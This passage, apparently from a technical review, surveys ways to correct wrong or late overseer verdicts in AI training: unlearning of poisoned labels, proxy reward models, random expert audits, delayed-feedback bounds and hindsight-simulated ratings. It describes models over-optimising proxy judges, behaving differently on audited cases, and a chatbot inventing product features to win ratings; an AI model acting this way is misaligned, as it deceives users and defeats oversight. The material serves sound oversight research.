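When a system is in use, its own choices determine what the overseer sees, so the later verdicts depend on whether the model was misled. The table leaves out this effect and uses the same later verdicts in both cases. If the assistant rewrites with a probability equal to its estimate σ(w), and patches otherwise, it needs about 4.3 suggestions on average to collect three more verdicts on rewrites after the right first label. After the wrong label it needs about 6.1, so the error slows down the collection of the evidence that would correct it.

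Reinforcement learning trains a language model on outputs it has just written, raising the probability of those that score well. If a wrong verdict has taught the model a bad habit, many of the later training examples contain that habit. Correcting the labels on the stored examples does not supply the ones that a properly trained model would have written. A bandit learner with running sums has a version of this problem, but its estimates stay right on average as long as every option comes up now and then, whereas a language model cannot try every possible program.

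### Four remedies and their costs

Training again on the example with its corrected label is the remedy that takes the least storage and computation. The software needs to keep only the example and take one more training step, but part of the error remains, as in the table. Advertising platforms do the same when a click they have already trained on leads to a sale, and the effect of the first, wrong step also stays in their networks.

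Reversing the old step exactly would require a stored copy of it, with one number for each of the network's weights. For a network of 8 billion weights at two bytes each, a copy takes 16 gigabytes per verdict, or 16 terabytes for the 1,000 verdicts outstanding during a four-week delay. Reversing the step would still not account for how the mistake had changed later steps.

Developers can load the last checkpoint (a saved copy of the whole network) from before the wrong verdict, replace the label and replay everything since. This removes the wrong step and its effect on later steps, although the replayed examples still come from the model that learned the wrong verdict. The amount of extra training depends on how often corrections arrive. If 5% of verdicts on 10,000 suggestions turn out to be wrong and each correction triggers a replay of the last 1,000 suggestions, the software performs 500,000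 extra updates, 50 times the original training. If it collects a week's corrections first, each replay covers about 1,250 suggestions for every 250 new ones, or five times the original training. Developers who put an older version back into service without replaying avoid this extra training but lose every correct verdict since.

Machine unlearning methods try to approximate the network that retraining without certain examples would produce, using a fraction of the computation. Most began as a way to honour requests to delete personal data.

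### What unlearning recovers

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), Goel, Prabhu and colleagues tested whether unlearning methods could repair a network after its developers discover that some of the training data was wrong. They trained image classifiers on data with two kinds of error. In the poisoning test, they added a small patch of white pixels to some images and labelled them all as one class, so that the network would learn to choose that class whenever the patch appeared. In the confusion test, they swapped half the labels between two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. The wrong data usually made up 1% of the training set, and they gave each method between 10% and 100% of the wrong examples.

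Even full retraining, the compute-intensive standard that faster methods imitate, failed to remove the poisoning when the developers had found less than 80% of the bad examples. There were only 500 bad examples in total, and those left in the data were enough to teach the network the trick again. In the confusion test, retraining improved steadily as the share of identified errors grew. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also rejects retraining as the gold standard in this setting, since the data the developers keep still contains errors they have not found. An overseer has the same problem when some faulty judgments remain untraced, and more computation does not solve it.

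One method, selective synaptic dampening, estimates how much each weight matters to the bad examples compared with the rest, and shrinks the weights that matter disproportionately to the bad ones. Given only 10% of the bad examples, it removed the poisoning, but it also cut accuracy on unaffected images by about 9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. It did nothing for the confused classes. Goel and colleagues traced the difference to how concentrated the damage was. A few weights were up to about 800 times as important to the poisoned images as to the others, while no weight reached 200 times in the confusion test.

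An overseer who is too lenient towards rewrites in general makes an error more like those in the confusion test than those in the poisoning test, because it affects a broad category and has no single trigger. The overseer's error is easier to correct for two reasons, though. Goel and colleagues assumed that developers know which labels are wrong but not the right ones, whereas a final verdict supplies the right label. Also, when there are only two labels, knowing that one is wrong reveals the right one. In a test on medical scans with two classes, a method that pushes the network away from its old outputs on the bad examples did much better than it had on the ten-class images.

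Santana and Cordeiro (2026), in *Forget or Fine-tune?*, compared five low-compute remedies on image classifiers trained with wrong labels. Each remedy ran for 10 passes over the data, while training from scratch on the small images took 200. The remedy closest to reversal trains the network to do worse on the mislabelled images. It was the weakest of the five and became less stable as errors grew more common, except in the open-set tests described below. Continuing to train on only the correctly labelled images, and letting the network forget the rest, came very close to full retraining when the errors were swaps between similar classes.

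The most reliable methods either gave each mislabelled image a random new label or changed only the weights most involved in the errors. They did especially well when the errors depended on the content of the image, which is the most likely pattern for a human reviewer's mistakes. When half the labels in a 100-class dataset were wrong in this way, random relabelling came within about three percentage points of retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.1. On 310,000 web photographs of food, an estimated 20% of them mislabelled, it came within 1.1 points and took 41 minutes instead of 422, though this comparison is based on a single run.

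A network retrained without the wrong examples was not always the right target for a correction. When those examples were photographs of things outside the ten classes, the network trained on all the data did better, scoring 95.1% against 91.0% when such photographs made up 60% of the training images. A network can learn something about images in general even from a badly labelled image. By the same reasoning, a team that finds a wrong verdict would do better to keep the example and correct the label than to delete both.

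*COLUR* (2025) supports this advice. In its experiments, unlearning methods did worse than methods designed to learn from noisy labels, because unlearning weakens the influence of wrong labels without supplying better ones. The paper's method alternates between unlearning and relearning with improved labels, and it reached lower error rates than either group.

Sometimes the developers no longer have the training data at all. Mozafari and colleagues then estimate the damage from a substitute. They collect a small set of new examples, introduce the suspected error on purpose, and train the faulty network on them briefly so that the fault gets worse. The change in the weights indicates the direction of the damage, and they subtract a multiple of it:

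corrected weights = current weights − α × (weights after the extra training − current weights)

The multiple α has to fit the damage that remains. In the single-weight example, the α that would have reversed the damage exactly was 1 immediately, 0.76 after one later verdict and 0.46 after three. For a hidden trigger, Mozafari and colleagues choose the smallest α at which the trigger works on no more than 1% of the new examples. They report that the method nearly eliminates triggers and recovers much of the accuracy lost to wrong labels. It relies on the damage being roughly a separate direction in the weights, and they tested it only on image classifiers. A team could in principle apply it to a reviewer's known blind spot by training the network briefly on faulty rewrites marked as sound, then subtracting the resulting change in the weights.

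Developers who correct a wrong verdict have to decide how much other learning to discard with it. *DATACUPID* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2026) studied a related choice in a simulated market where buyers learn the value of datasets by training models on them. Partway through, the experiment corrupted 20% of the labels in one dataset and announced the change. A learner that discarded only its estimates for that dataset had a mean regret of 40,545, against 46,820 for one that discarded everything, and the advantage held up statistically across ten splits of the data. So after a revision it helps to keep evidence that the revision does not affect. But the learner kept a separate estimate for each pair of buyer and dataset, which makes it easy to see what to discard. Both learners also discarded the old estimates for the revised dataset, and the revision made the labels worse instead of correcting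 them, so the experiment does not show whether a network that has learned a wrong verdict can recover from it.

### Waiting for the right label

Developers can avoid wrong verdicts by training only on final ones, which leaves the network merely out of date. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Botos, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how much accuracy a network loses to this delay when it trains continuously on a changing stream of images. At each step the network classified a new batch of 64 or 128 images, which gave the accuracy measurement, and then trained on the labels from d batches earlier and on older examples from a memory. The paper also tested a remedy that trains on remembered examples resembling the newest unlabelled images.

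| Image stream | Accuracy lost at a delay of 10 batches (percentage points) | Share the remedy recovered | Accuracy lost at a delay of 100 batches (percentage points) | Share the remedy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, classified by location | 4.5 | 33% | 8.6 | 16% |
| Landmarks | 7.8 | 100% | 9.3 | 87% |
| Satellite images | 2.5 | 140% | about 7 | 45% |
| Yearbook portraits | 5 | 1% | 34 | 0% |

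Most of the drop in accuracy on landmarks came with the first 10 batches of delay, and accuracy on photographs fell from 20.2% to 11.7% at the longest delay. Accuracy fell most on the portraits because 100 batches were a third of the stream, and men's appearance changed sharply in the 1970s. At that delay, the network's accuracy stagnated until labels from the new period arrived. Extra computing recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

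Botos and colleagues also had a copy of the network guess the missing labels, then trained on those guesses as the network's own provisional verdicts. This did worse than training only on late labels for the photographs and landmarks, and made little difference on the other two streams. The guesses used half of a fixed computing budget that would have been more useful for training on real labels. An independent reviewer might give better provisional verdicts than the network, but these experiments did not include one.

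Training mainly on the newest labels to arrive also lowered accuracy. On the landmark images, replacing the newest labelled examples with a random selection from memory raised accuracy, because the newest labels described a period that had already passed and the network was fitting that period. Remembered images that resembled the current ones helped most, nearly doubling accuracy.

### Updating the judge: an experiment with language models

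The methods in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* and its successors repair a classifier after training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, a May 2026 paper, a quick, imperfect judge supplies provisional verdicts throughout training, and an expert whose feedback is scarce repeatedly corrects the judge.

The experiments used a strong language model in place of a human expert. In one task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, learned to write 1,000-word short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the first experiment for a research proposal in AI alignment, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The expert wrote a detailed critique of each output and gave it a score from 0 to 100. A copy of the small model served as the proxy reward model, grading outputs in the expert's place.

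To set a ceiling, the researchers trained each small model directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 graded outputs. This raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They measured every method that used fewer expert scores by the share of that gain it achieved. Training against the unimproved proxy achieved 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans before the expert's scores began to fall, usually within a few hundred steps, while the proxy's scores kept rising.

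In one version of the protocol, the expert's feedback changes only the instructions that the proxy receives:

1. The current model writes a fresh set of outputs.
2. The expert critiques and scores them, and the software adds the results to a store.
3. The expert model compares ten of its own gradings with the proxy's and writes a grading guide for the proxy. The researchers generate 10 or 20 such guides, test them on 800 to 960 outputs with expert scores, and combine the three that agree best with the expert.
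4. The small model trains for 50 steps on the proxy's scores, averaged over several gradings of each output.
5. The expert scores about 100 new outputs.
6. If the expert's average has fallen by a standard deviation or more, the process returns to step 1. Otherwise training continues from step 4.

In this version, the expert put most of their effort into checking for over-optimisation and choosing between guides, which left little for teaching the proxy.

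The other version fine-tunes the proxy, changing its weights. The researchers first trained the proxy on the expert's critiques of the untrained model's outputs. Every 250 to 800 steps, they paused the model's training, collected critiques of its latest outputs, trained the proxy on them, and then resumed training the model.

| Expert feedback to the proxy | Stories (Qwen3-8B): share of the possible gain | Research plans (Haiku 4.5): share of the possible gain |
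|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 39% |
| Grading guides or examples in the instructions | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, smaller budgets | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning, largest budget | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

For research plans, the new instructions did no better than leaving the proxy unchanged. Fine-tuning worked much better, but it raised the proxy's agreement with the expert only with thousands of samples and repeated training. With a small number of critiques, it lowered agreement. An organisation whose specialists produce a few dozen corrections a month could make its automatic judge worse by training on them directly.

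The written critiques mattered more than the scores. A proxy trained on critiques alone did as well as one trained on both. A proxy trained only to predict the scores was far easier to exploit, even with as much data as the largest budget allowed. Training against it began to lower the expert's scores within 200 steps of every update.

### Did the updates undo the exploitation?

The researchers had found over-optimisation difficult to reverse, so they designed the instruction-based protocol to avoid it, checking the expert's score every 50 steps. They did not test how far a corrected proxy could bring back a model that had badly over-optimised. The limited evidence on this comes from the later rounds of training.

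In the story task, the researchers changed only the instructions, updating the grading guides four times, and the expert's score hardly rose after the first update. By step 350, when the model had trained against the original proxy, even fresh feedback generally failed to restore the proxy's initial agreement with the expert. The model was now producing outputs that the proxy judged less accurately, and better instructions did not make up for this.

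Fine-tuning on full critiques kept the expert's scores rising over several rounds, so an update could at least prevent further exploitation and allow new progress. Corrections to the proxy that learned only from scores were short-lived. Each update sharply improved its agreement with the expert on the model's current outputs, but a few hundred steps later the agreement had collapsed because training had moved the model to new outputs that the proxy misjudged. Agreement was also a poor warning signal, since in later rounds the expert's score sometimes fell while the proxy's agreement with it was still positive. Estimates based on the size of each training step mostly predicted improvement when the score was falling. The researchers suggest that incoherent or very long outputs can make quality collapse suddenly.

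The clearest comparison comes from the story task, where the researchers used the proxy from each successive round of fine-tuning to train a fresh copy of the original model. The proxies from the second and third rounds recovered all of the possible gain. The proxy from the first round did not, although it graded the untrained model's outputs about as well as the others. It was trained only on expert critiques of those early outputs, while the later proxies were also trained on critiques of what the model wrote after training had pushed it towards high scores. Outputs from a misled model were therefore useful for training the proxy, even though they are poor material for training the model itself.

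Restarting with a better judge resembles the checkpoint remedy but improves on it, because the fresh model generates its own data and so does not inherit the old model's examples. It requires a complete training run. Continuing from the existing model with the largest budget also recovered the full gain, so a restart was not necessary in this task, as long as the proxy had learned from enough critiques and the model had not yet gone far wrong.

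None of the updates revised an earlier verdict. Between two rounds of expert feedback in the smallest story set-up, the model trained on about 32,000 of its own stories (500 steps of 64), all scored by the proxy. The expert then critiqued 1,500 new stories. The software did not recheck the 32,000 scores to find the wrong ones. It left their effects in the weights and relied on better scores from then on, as in the third column of the single-weight table.

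The design also leaves out the harm that delay can cause, because training stops while the expert reads and the model makes no decisions based on outdated scores. A coding assistant in daily use would keep making suggestions during a four-week review, and if it also kept training, the old proxy would score all of them. The study covered only two tasks, with one or two runs of each method, and runs that differed only in their random starting point could give noticeably different results.

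## Expert audits that cover only some cases

An expert who needs an hour for each suggestion cannot check fifty a day, so most of the reviewer's provisional verdicts will stand, including the wrong ones. Auditing a random sample and giving the corrections extra weight, as Lee and Kosorok do, can still remove the resulting bias.

### Scaling up the corrections

Let m be the reviewer's provisional verdict on a suggestion and f the final verdict that an expert would give. The expert audits each suggestion with probability p, and the software records

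- m + (f − m)/p, if the expert audits the suggestion
- m, if not

When an expert audits each suggestion with probability p, the record is m + (f − m)/p if the suggestion is audited and m if it isn't, where m is the overseer's judgment and f is the expert's. The average record is p × [m + (f − m)/p] + (1 − p) × m = m + (f − m) = f, so the record is right on average for every suggestion. For example, if a fault counts as 1 and p = 0.1, an approved rewrite that the expert finds faulty enters the running sum as 10. For each such rewrite, on average nine other missed faults go unaudited and stay at 0, so the ten records add up to the true total. Running sums can also be corrected this way when judgments are revised later, by adding the difference between the new and old judgments. Here that difference is multiplied by 1/p.

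The multiplier adds noise. Where the reviewer was right, f − m is 0 and the record is exact whether or not an audit takes place. Where the reviewer was wrong by a full point, the correction is 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its variance is (1 − p)/p, or 9 when p is 0.1. In general the added variance is

(f − m)² (1 − p)/p

If 5% of verdicts are wrong by a full point, the variance averages 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 per case. Over 10,000 suggestions, the corrections should total 500, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.45), or about 67.

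The hurried reviewer's provisional verdicts still reduce variance in this scheme. Without them, the software would have to record f/p for audited cases and 0 for the rest. Every faulty suggestion would then add a variance of 9, not just the ones the reviewer misjudged. If 15% of suggestions are faulty, the average variance would be 1.35 per case, three times as much as with the verdicts.

The effect on regret follows from the bound for exponential weights, though this calculation does not come from a paper. In the full-information bound (ln N)/η + ηT/8, the second term is η/2 times 1/4, the largest variance that losses between 0 and 1 can have across the options, summed over T decisions. Audit noise with an average variance of v raises 1/4 to 1/4 + v, and the best η then gives √(2(1/4 + v)T ln N), leaving out terms that are small while η is much smaller than p. For two options, 10,000 suggestions,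 5% wrong verdicts and audits that finish immediately:

| Share audited | Expected audits | Added variance per case | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 2.45 | 193 |
| 5% | 500 | 0.95 | 129 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.45 | 99 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.05 | 64 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0 | 59 |

Missed faults in 5% of rewrites could add up to 500 if never corrected. Auditing even 2% of cases is much better than leaving the faults uncorrected. When the audit share p is small, the added variance is roughly the reviewer's error rate divided by p, so a team with an accurate reviewer can audit fewer cases.

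Under bandit feedback, the estimate usually also divides each fault's value by the probability that the assistant chose that option, which makes the noise worse. If that probability is 0.2 and a tenth of cases are audited, one discovered fault counts as 1/(0.2 × 0.1) = 50 in the sum.

### Why the draw must be random

Suppose the expert has time to audit a tenth of the suggestions and chooses the ones that users complain about. In the running example, rewrites have a recorded loss rate of 5% and a true rate of 20%, so the corrections need to add 15 percentage points. If complaints lead the expert to 40% of the missed faults, multiplying the corrections by 10 adds 60 points and raises the recorded rate to 65%. If the expert finds only 2% because most of the faults are silent, multiplying by 10 adds 3 points, and rewriting, at 8%, still looks better than patching, at 10%. The correct multiplier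 would be one divided by the chance that a missed fault gets audited, which nobody knows.

Complaints can still guide the expert if the software treats them separately. The expert could audit every suggestion that draws a complaint and a random tenth of the others, and the software would give these audits weights of 1 and 10, respectively. Within each group, the chance of an audit is known and does not depend on whether the reviewer was wrong.

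If the expert reads only the assistant's large changes, small ones are never audited, and giving the audited cases more weight cannot make up for that. Training would then not stop the assistant from drifting towards faults that fit into small changes. Choosing which cases to audit at random, regardless of content, and only after the assistant has made its suggestion also prevents it from behaving differently on the cases the expert will see.

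Researchers have studied the extreme version, in which the learner has no provisional verdicts at all, under the name label-efficient prediction. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, considered a forecaster who sees an outcome only by asking for it, a limited number of times. They found matching upper and lower bounds for a fixed number of requests. Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023), in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, quote the lower bound in the form

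c × n √(ln(N − 1)/m)

where n is the number of decisions, N the number of options, m the number of outcomes seen and c a constant. Leaving out the constant and the logarithm, 1,000 outcomes in 10,000 decisions give about 316, against 100 with every outcome. A learner that wants regret of order √n in the worst case must therefore see a fixed share of the outcomes, however long it runs.

The requirement is much weaker if the average regret per decision only has to shrink to zero eventually, a property called Hannan consistency. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz prove that a number of requests of order (ln n)(ln ln n)² over n decisions is enough. For 10,000 decisions, that is about 45 requests before constants. With so few requests, the lower bound allows an average regret of around 0.15 per decision, so the guarantee has little practical value at this scale.

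According to Castro and colleagues, the best rule for requesting outcomes in the worst case is to flip a coin, ignoring past actions and performance. On easier problems, their learner can instead use the weighted yes-or-no forecasts of several sources, requesting the outcome more often when the sources disagree. If sources with a share x of the total weight forecast "yes", a request probability of 4x(1 − x) + η/3, capped at 1, preserves the regret bound of a learner that sees every outcome. Ignoring the small η term, this probability is 1 at an even split, 0.36 at 90% agreement and 0.04 at 99%. It depends on the learner's state, but the learner fixes it before seeing the outcome and then divides the observed losses by it, so the loss estimates stay unbiased.

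If one source is better than all the others by Δ on average in every round, this learner needs roughly √n/Δ² outcomes over n decisions. For Δ = 0.1, it needs an outcome for every decision when n is 10,000, but for only about one in ten when n is a million.

### Cases under review at once

Audits also take time. If the expert team samples 10% of suggestions and each verdict takes 1,000 further suggestions to arrive, about 100 cases are open at any moment. A team that can follow only ten cases at once will complete at most about 100 in the run of 10,000 suggestions.

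Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2025), in *Capacity-Constrained Online Learning with Delays*, built this limit into the theory of late verdicts. Their learner can follow at most C past decisions at a time. It must follow a decision continuously until the verdict arrives, and if it stops early or never starts, the verdict is lost for good. An adversary fixes all losses and delays in advance. When every verdict takes d rounds, the best possible regret with K options, up to constants, is

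- full information: √((d + 1)T ln K), with a small fixed number of slots
- bandit feedback: √(TK(1 + d/C) + Td ln K)

With full information, the rate is the same as with unlimited capacity, even though two slots with a delay of 100 can yield at most about 200 verdicts from 10,000 decisions. The method cuts the run into batches of at least d/(C − 1) decisions, takes the same option throughout each batch, and tracks one randomly chosen decision per batch, whose expected loss equals the batch's average loss. In the coin-toss construction for late verdicts, all the losses in a block are the same, so one verdict per block gives the learner as much information as all of them.

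With bandit feedback, each open case reveals the loss of only one option, so the learner needs more of them. The number of slots that recovers the unlimited rate is of order K/ln K, or of order d if that is smaller. For T = 10,000 and d = 100, the formula gives, without its constants:

| Slots C | 2 options | 50 options |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,647 | 7,376 |
| 3 | 1,175 | 4,591 |
| 13 | 931 | 2,874 |
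| 50 | 868 | 2,326 |
| 100 | 856 | 2,216 |

K/ln K is about 3 for two options and about 13 for fifty. Beyond those numbers of slots, the remaining gains are modest.

These rates describe how regret grows but leave out constants, which are large. The full-information bound for the batch method is 12√(Tb ln K) + 3√(dT ln K), where b is the batch length. With two options, two slots and a delay of 100, the bound is about 12,500, which exceeds the maximum possible regret of 10,000. Extra verdicts also help in a stable codebase in ways they do not in the worst case. Separating a 10% fault rate from a 20% one by two standard errors takes about 100 audited suggestions, even if each audit covers both a patch and a rewrite. A team with two slots and a four-week delay would complete about 20.

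### Verdicts that take different times

When delays vary, a team with few slots that follows only the cases that finish quickly brings back the bias of complaint-driven audits, because slow cases may differ from fast ones. Ryabchenko and colleagues avoid this by giving each case a random deadline when it opens and dropping the case if the deadline passes before the verdict arrives. The deadlines come from a heavy-tailed distribution under which the chance of outlasting a delay of d is proportional to C/(d + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The team therefore receives slow verdicts less often than fast ones, but always has some chance of receiving each verdict, and the software divides the verdict by that chance.

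If all the slots are full when a new case comes up, the learner loses that verdict, which adds at most 1 to its regret. Keeping this rare requires on the order of ln T slots, about 9 for 10,000 decisions and 14 for a million. With that many slots, regret under full information is within a constant factor of the rate with unlimited slots, √((D + T) ln K), where D is the total delay. Bandit feedback requires on the order of (K ln T)/ln K slots.

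The guarantee is weaker if the team can neither drop a case nor predict how long it will take, because a few cases that never finish can then fill every slot. If T and D are known, a capacity of order √T (about 100 slots for 10,000 decisions) is still always enough to match the rate achieved with unlimited capacity.

*Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) extends the results to choices from a continuous range, such as a model's weights. If each verdict gives the slope of the loss, ln T + 1 slots are enough to match the rate achieved with unlimited slots, up to constants. Two slots are enough when every delay is the same known number. Whether a fixed number of slots is also enough for arbitrary delays is an open question.

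If a verdict reveals only the size of the loss, the part of the regret that comes from exploration grows by a factor of (1 + σ/C)^(1/4), where σ is the largest number of verdicts outstanding at once and C is the number of slots. With σ = 400 and C = 20, that factor is about 2.1.

The 2026 paper also adds a simpler schedule. The learner decides at random whether to follow each case, and follows every chosen case to the end. All verdicts then have the same weight, which makes the estimates less noisy than they are with random deadlines. To keep the slots from filling up, the proof sets the probability of following a case at C/(8(σ + 1)), so that on average at most about an eighth of the capacity is in use.

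Ryabchenko and colleagues compared the two schedules, coin-flip selection and random deadlines, in simulations of a million rounds, with delays averaging 400 rounds and a peak backlog of about 467 cases. They arranged the losses so that the informative cases took longer, which is plausible for expert review, where hard cases are slow. When verdicts revealed the slope of the loss, coin-flip selection did nearly as well as following every case, even with 20 slots, and random deadlines caught up as capacity grew. When verdicts revealed only the size of the loss, coin-flip selection had consistently lower regret than random deadlines, but neither matched unlimited capacity, even with 160 slots.

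Both papers assume that losses and delays do not depend on the learner's actions. A system that changes its behaviour because of the audits falls outside that assumption, and the 2026 paper leaves this case to future work.

### Holding the error rate at a target

An overseer may care less about which option is best than about keeping faults below a fixed rate. Online conformal risk control does this by moving a threshold after each verdict. In its usual form, a model returns a set of possible answers, and the threshold sets how large the set is. For the coding assistant, let r be a level of caution. The assistant releases a suggestion only if its confidence is above r, and at r = 1 it releases nothing. The loss L is 1 if it releases a faulty suggestion and 0 otherwise. With a target rate α and a step size η, each verdict changes the threshold by

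η(L − α)

If α is 5% and η is 0.02, a fault raises r by 0.019 and any other outcome lowers it by 0.001, so one fault balances nineteen decisions without a fault.

The effect of delay follows from a short argument. Let the excess be the number of faults so far minus α times the number of decisions. The starting threshold is between 0 and 1, and r has moved by η times the part of the excess whose verdicts have arrived. Take the last decision at which r was below 1. The verdicts that had arrived by then account for an excess of less than 1/η. At most d verdicts were outstanding, and these and the decision itself can add at most d + 1 faults. After that decision the assistant releases nothing, so the excess can only fall. It is therefore never above 1/η + d + 1, and after t decisions

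average error ≤ α + 1/(ηt) + (d + 1)/t

A delay of d adds a term of order d/t to the bound after t decisions. With these settings, the bound after 10,000 decisions is about 5.5% without delay, 6.5% with a delay of 100 and 15.5% with a delay of 1,000. After 100,000 decisions, the bound with a delay of 1,000 falls to about 6.1%.

The penalty is smaller than in the regret bounds, where a delay of 100 adds an average of order √(d/t), or 0.1 per decision, because the aim here is only to meet a target, which an assistant can do by releasing nothing. Late verdicts can push the assistant toward releasing nothing. If 100 outstanding suggestions all turn out to be faulty, r rises by 1.9 and needs 1,900 faultless decisions, or 38 working days, to come back down. A smaller η reduces both the rise and the rate of decline, so it does not shorten the recovery.

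*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) uses the same update, with a loss observed after each action, to set how much other models' objections count against an AI agent's preferred action.

### A target error rate with few review slots

Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, combine the moving threshold with a limit of C open cases. Their method opens no case when the set of answers is empty or contains every possible answer, because the loss is then known in advance. Otherwise it opens the case with probability p and keeps it open until the longest possible delay has passed. Each verdict it receives moves the threshold by η(L − α)/p.

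A larger p brings in more verdicts but fills the slots more often, and verdicts lost to full slots bias the threshold. A smaller p makes each verdict count for more decisions, so a single one can push the threshold a long way. With the best p, the gap between the average error and the target is at most

B/(ηT) + 6.4 × (d/T)^(C/(C + 1))

where B is the range of the threshold and d the longest delay. For T = 10,000 and d = 100, the power term without its constant is 0.100 with one slot, 0.046 with two, 0.025 with four and 0.017 with eight, compared with 0.010 for unlimited capacity. A number of slots of order ln(T/d), here about 5, gives the unlimited rate up to constants. If the delays are independent random draws from a known distribution, the mean delay replaces the longest one in the bound, and the method can also stop following a case once its verdict has become unlikely to arrive soon.

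The experiments tested the method on four tasks with trained models and simulated delays, averaging results over 1,000 trials. The simplest baseline was a queue that tracked only the C most recent cases.

| Task | Decisions | Measure of error | Target | Mean delay | Slots the queue needed to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining tumours in medical images | 2,151 | Share of tumour missed | 0.10 | 32 | 8 |
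| Answering factual questions | 3,610 | Mismatch with the correct answer | 0.30 | 30 | 16 |
| Classifying images within a hierarchy | 20,000 | Distance from the correct class | 0.02 | 16 | not reached |
| Choosing radio beams | 20,000 | Share of signal quality lost | 0.20 | 20 | not reached |

With one slot, the queue's error on the tumour images stayed near 1 because it received only verdicts that arrived almost at once. The new method approached the target on all four tasks as capacity grew. With 32 slots, the areas it marked on the tumour images were as small as those of a method with unlimited capacity. With fewer slots, it kept the error down partly by being more cautious. In the beam task, for example, it offered about 7 of the 11 beams with one slot.

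In the last two tasks, the simulated delays came in long spells of fast or slow verdicts. The version that assumed independent delays did badly under these conditions. On the images, with four slots, its error approached twice the target when the spells were longest. The version that used only the longest possible delay stayed near the target however long the spells were, but it gave larger sets of answers. That version is the safer choice for an expert team whose backlog comes and goes.

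The simulated delays did not depend on the difficulty of the case. In practice, an expert probably takes longest on the suggestions that are hardest to judge. The bound for arbitrary delays covers this situation, provided that no verdict takes longer than the assumed maximum, but the experiments do not test it.

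## Judging advice after its outcome is known

An expert audit can correct a hurried reviewer's mistakes, but even an expert often cannot judge advice until the user has followed it and the result is known. A shopper who has just asked a chatbot about televisions can tell whether the conversation was clear and polite, but finds out only at home whether the television has the screen the chatbot promised.

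In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when developers train a chatbot on ratings that users give at the end of the conversation, a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In their alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the judge sees a simulated outcome before giving a rating.

### A rating that the advice has shaped

A user who rates advice immediately has to predict how well it will turn out, mostly from information the chatbot provided. The chatbot can earn a high rating by helping the user choose well or by making a poor choice look good. Liang and colleagues call the second result a positive illusion, which the chatbot creates by inventing or exaggerating good features and leaving out bad ones. Training therefore rewards the chatbot for causing the user's errors, whereas the hurried code reviewer in the earlier examples made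 errors unprompted.

They express the difference with two values. Let s be the true state of the world after the conversation, such as the actual features of each television, and z the user's state of mind. EU(s, z) is the user's expected total benefit if the world is in state s and the user acts as a person with state of mind z would.

- foresight value = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the user's own beliefs
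- hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from a world model, meaning a model that predicts outcomes

The user's state of mind affects both values because it determines what the user buys. It also affects the foresight value by determining how good the purchase appears, which the chatbot can change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a customer needs a television with an 8K screen. Buying one scores 1, buying a television without an 8K screen scores −1, and buying nothing scores 0. The listing doesn't give the resolution, and 30% of televisions with listings like this turn out to have an 8K screen.

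| What the chatbot tells the customer | Customer's belief that the screen is 8K | Decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The screen is 8K | 90% | Buys | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 |
| The listing does not give the resolution | 30% | Does not buy | 0 | 0 |

Training on the foresight value rewards the false claim, and training on the hindsight value rewards the honest answer.

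Real outcomes take time, and letting people suffer the results of bad advice to collect training data would be wrong as well as expensive. Liang and colleagues therefore use a language model to simulate the outcome. The simulation must not depend on the advice, which developers can arrange by leaving the conversation out of the world model's instructions. The world model may still be wrong. If it estimates a 40% chance of an 8K screen, the sale has a hindsight value of −0.2 instead of −0.4. But nothing the chatbot tells the customer can raise that 40%, so inflating the customer's expectations does not in itself benefit the chatbot.

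A large enough error in the simulator would still cause problems, although the paper does not work through this case. If the world model puts the chance at 60%, the sale has a value of 0.2, and training rewards the chatbot for making it, even through a false claim. The chatbot could learn to steer customers towards whatever the simulator overrates, just as language models learn to produce whatever a proxy reward model overrates. The simulated verdict has no delay, but no real verdict ever replaces it, so its errors stay in the training data.

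The simulation must also run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it stops after N steps, the estimated difference in benefit between two chatbots is wrong by at most

γ^(N+1) × (largest reward − smallest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ, a number below 1, is the weight that each step carries relative to the one before. If each step is a day, γ is 0.99 and daily rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true difference can be at most 100. Simulating a month leaves a possible error of about 73, and simulating 500 days reduces it to about 0.65.

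### Three kinds of adviser

Liang and colleagues built settings for shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, each with ten categories, such as laptops or Italian restaurants. In each conversation, the user had one requirement, sometimes also preferred a low price, and chose among three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see a table of the features, with some entries blank, but the user had to ask the chatbot about them.

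The chatbots were Meta's open models Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome and acted as judge. It compared two conversations and picked the one with the better service, either right after the customer's decision or after learning how the purchase turned out. This gave 11,000 preference pairs for each task, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. With partial hindsight, the judge learned only limited facts about the outcome, mainly whether the chosen item met the requirement, while with oracle hindsight it learned everything.

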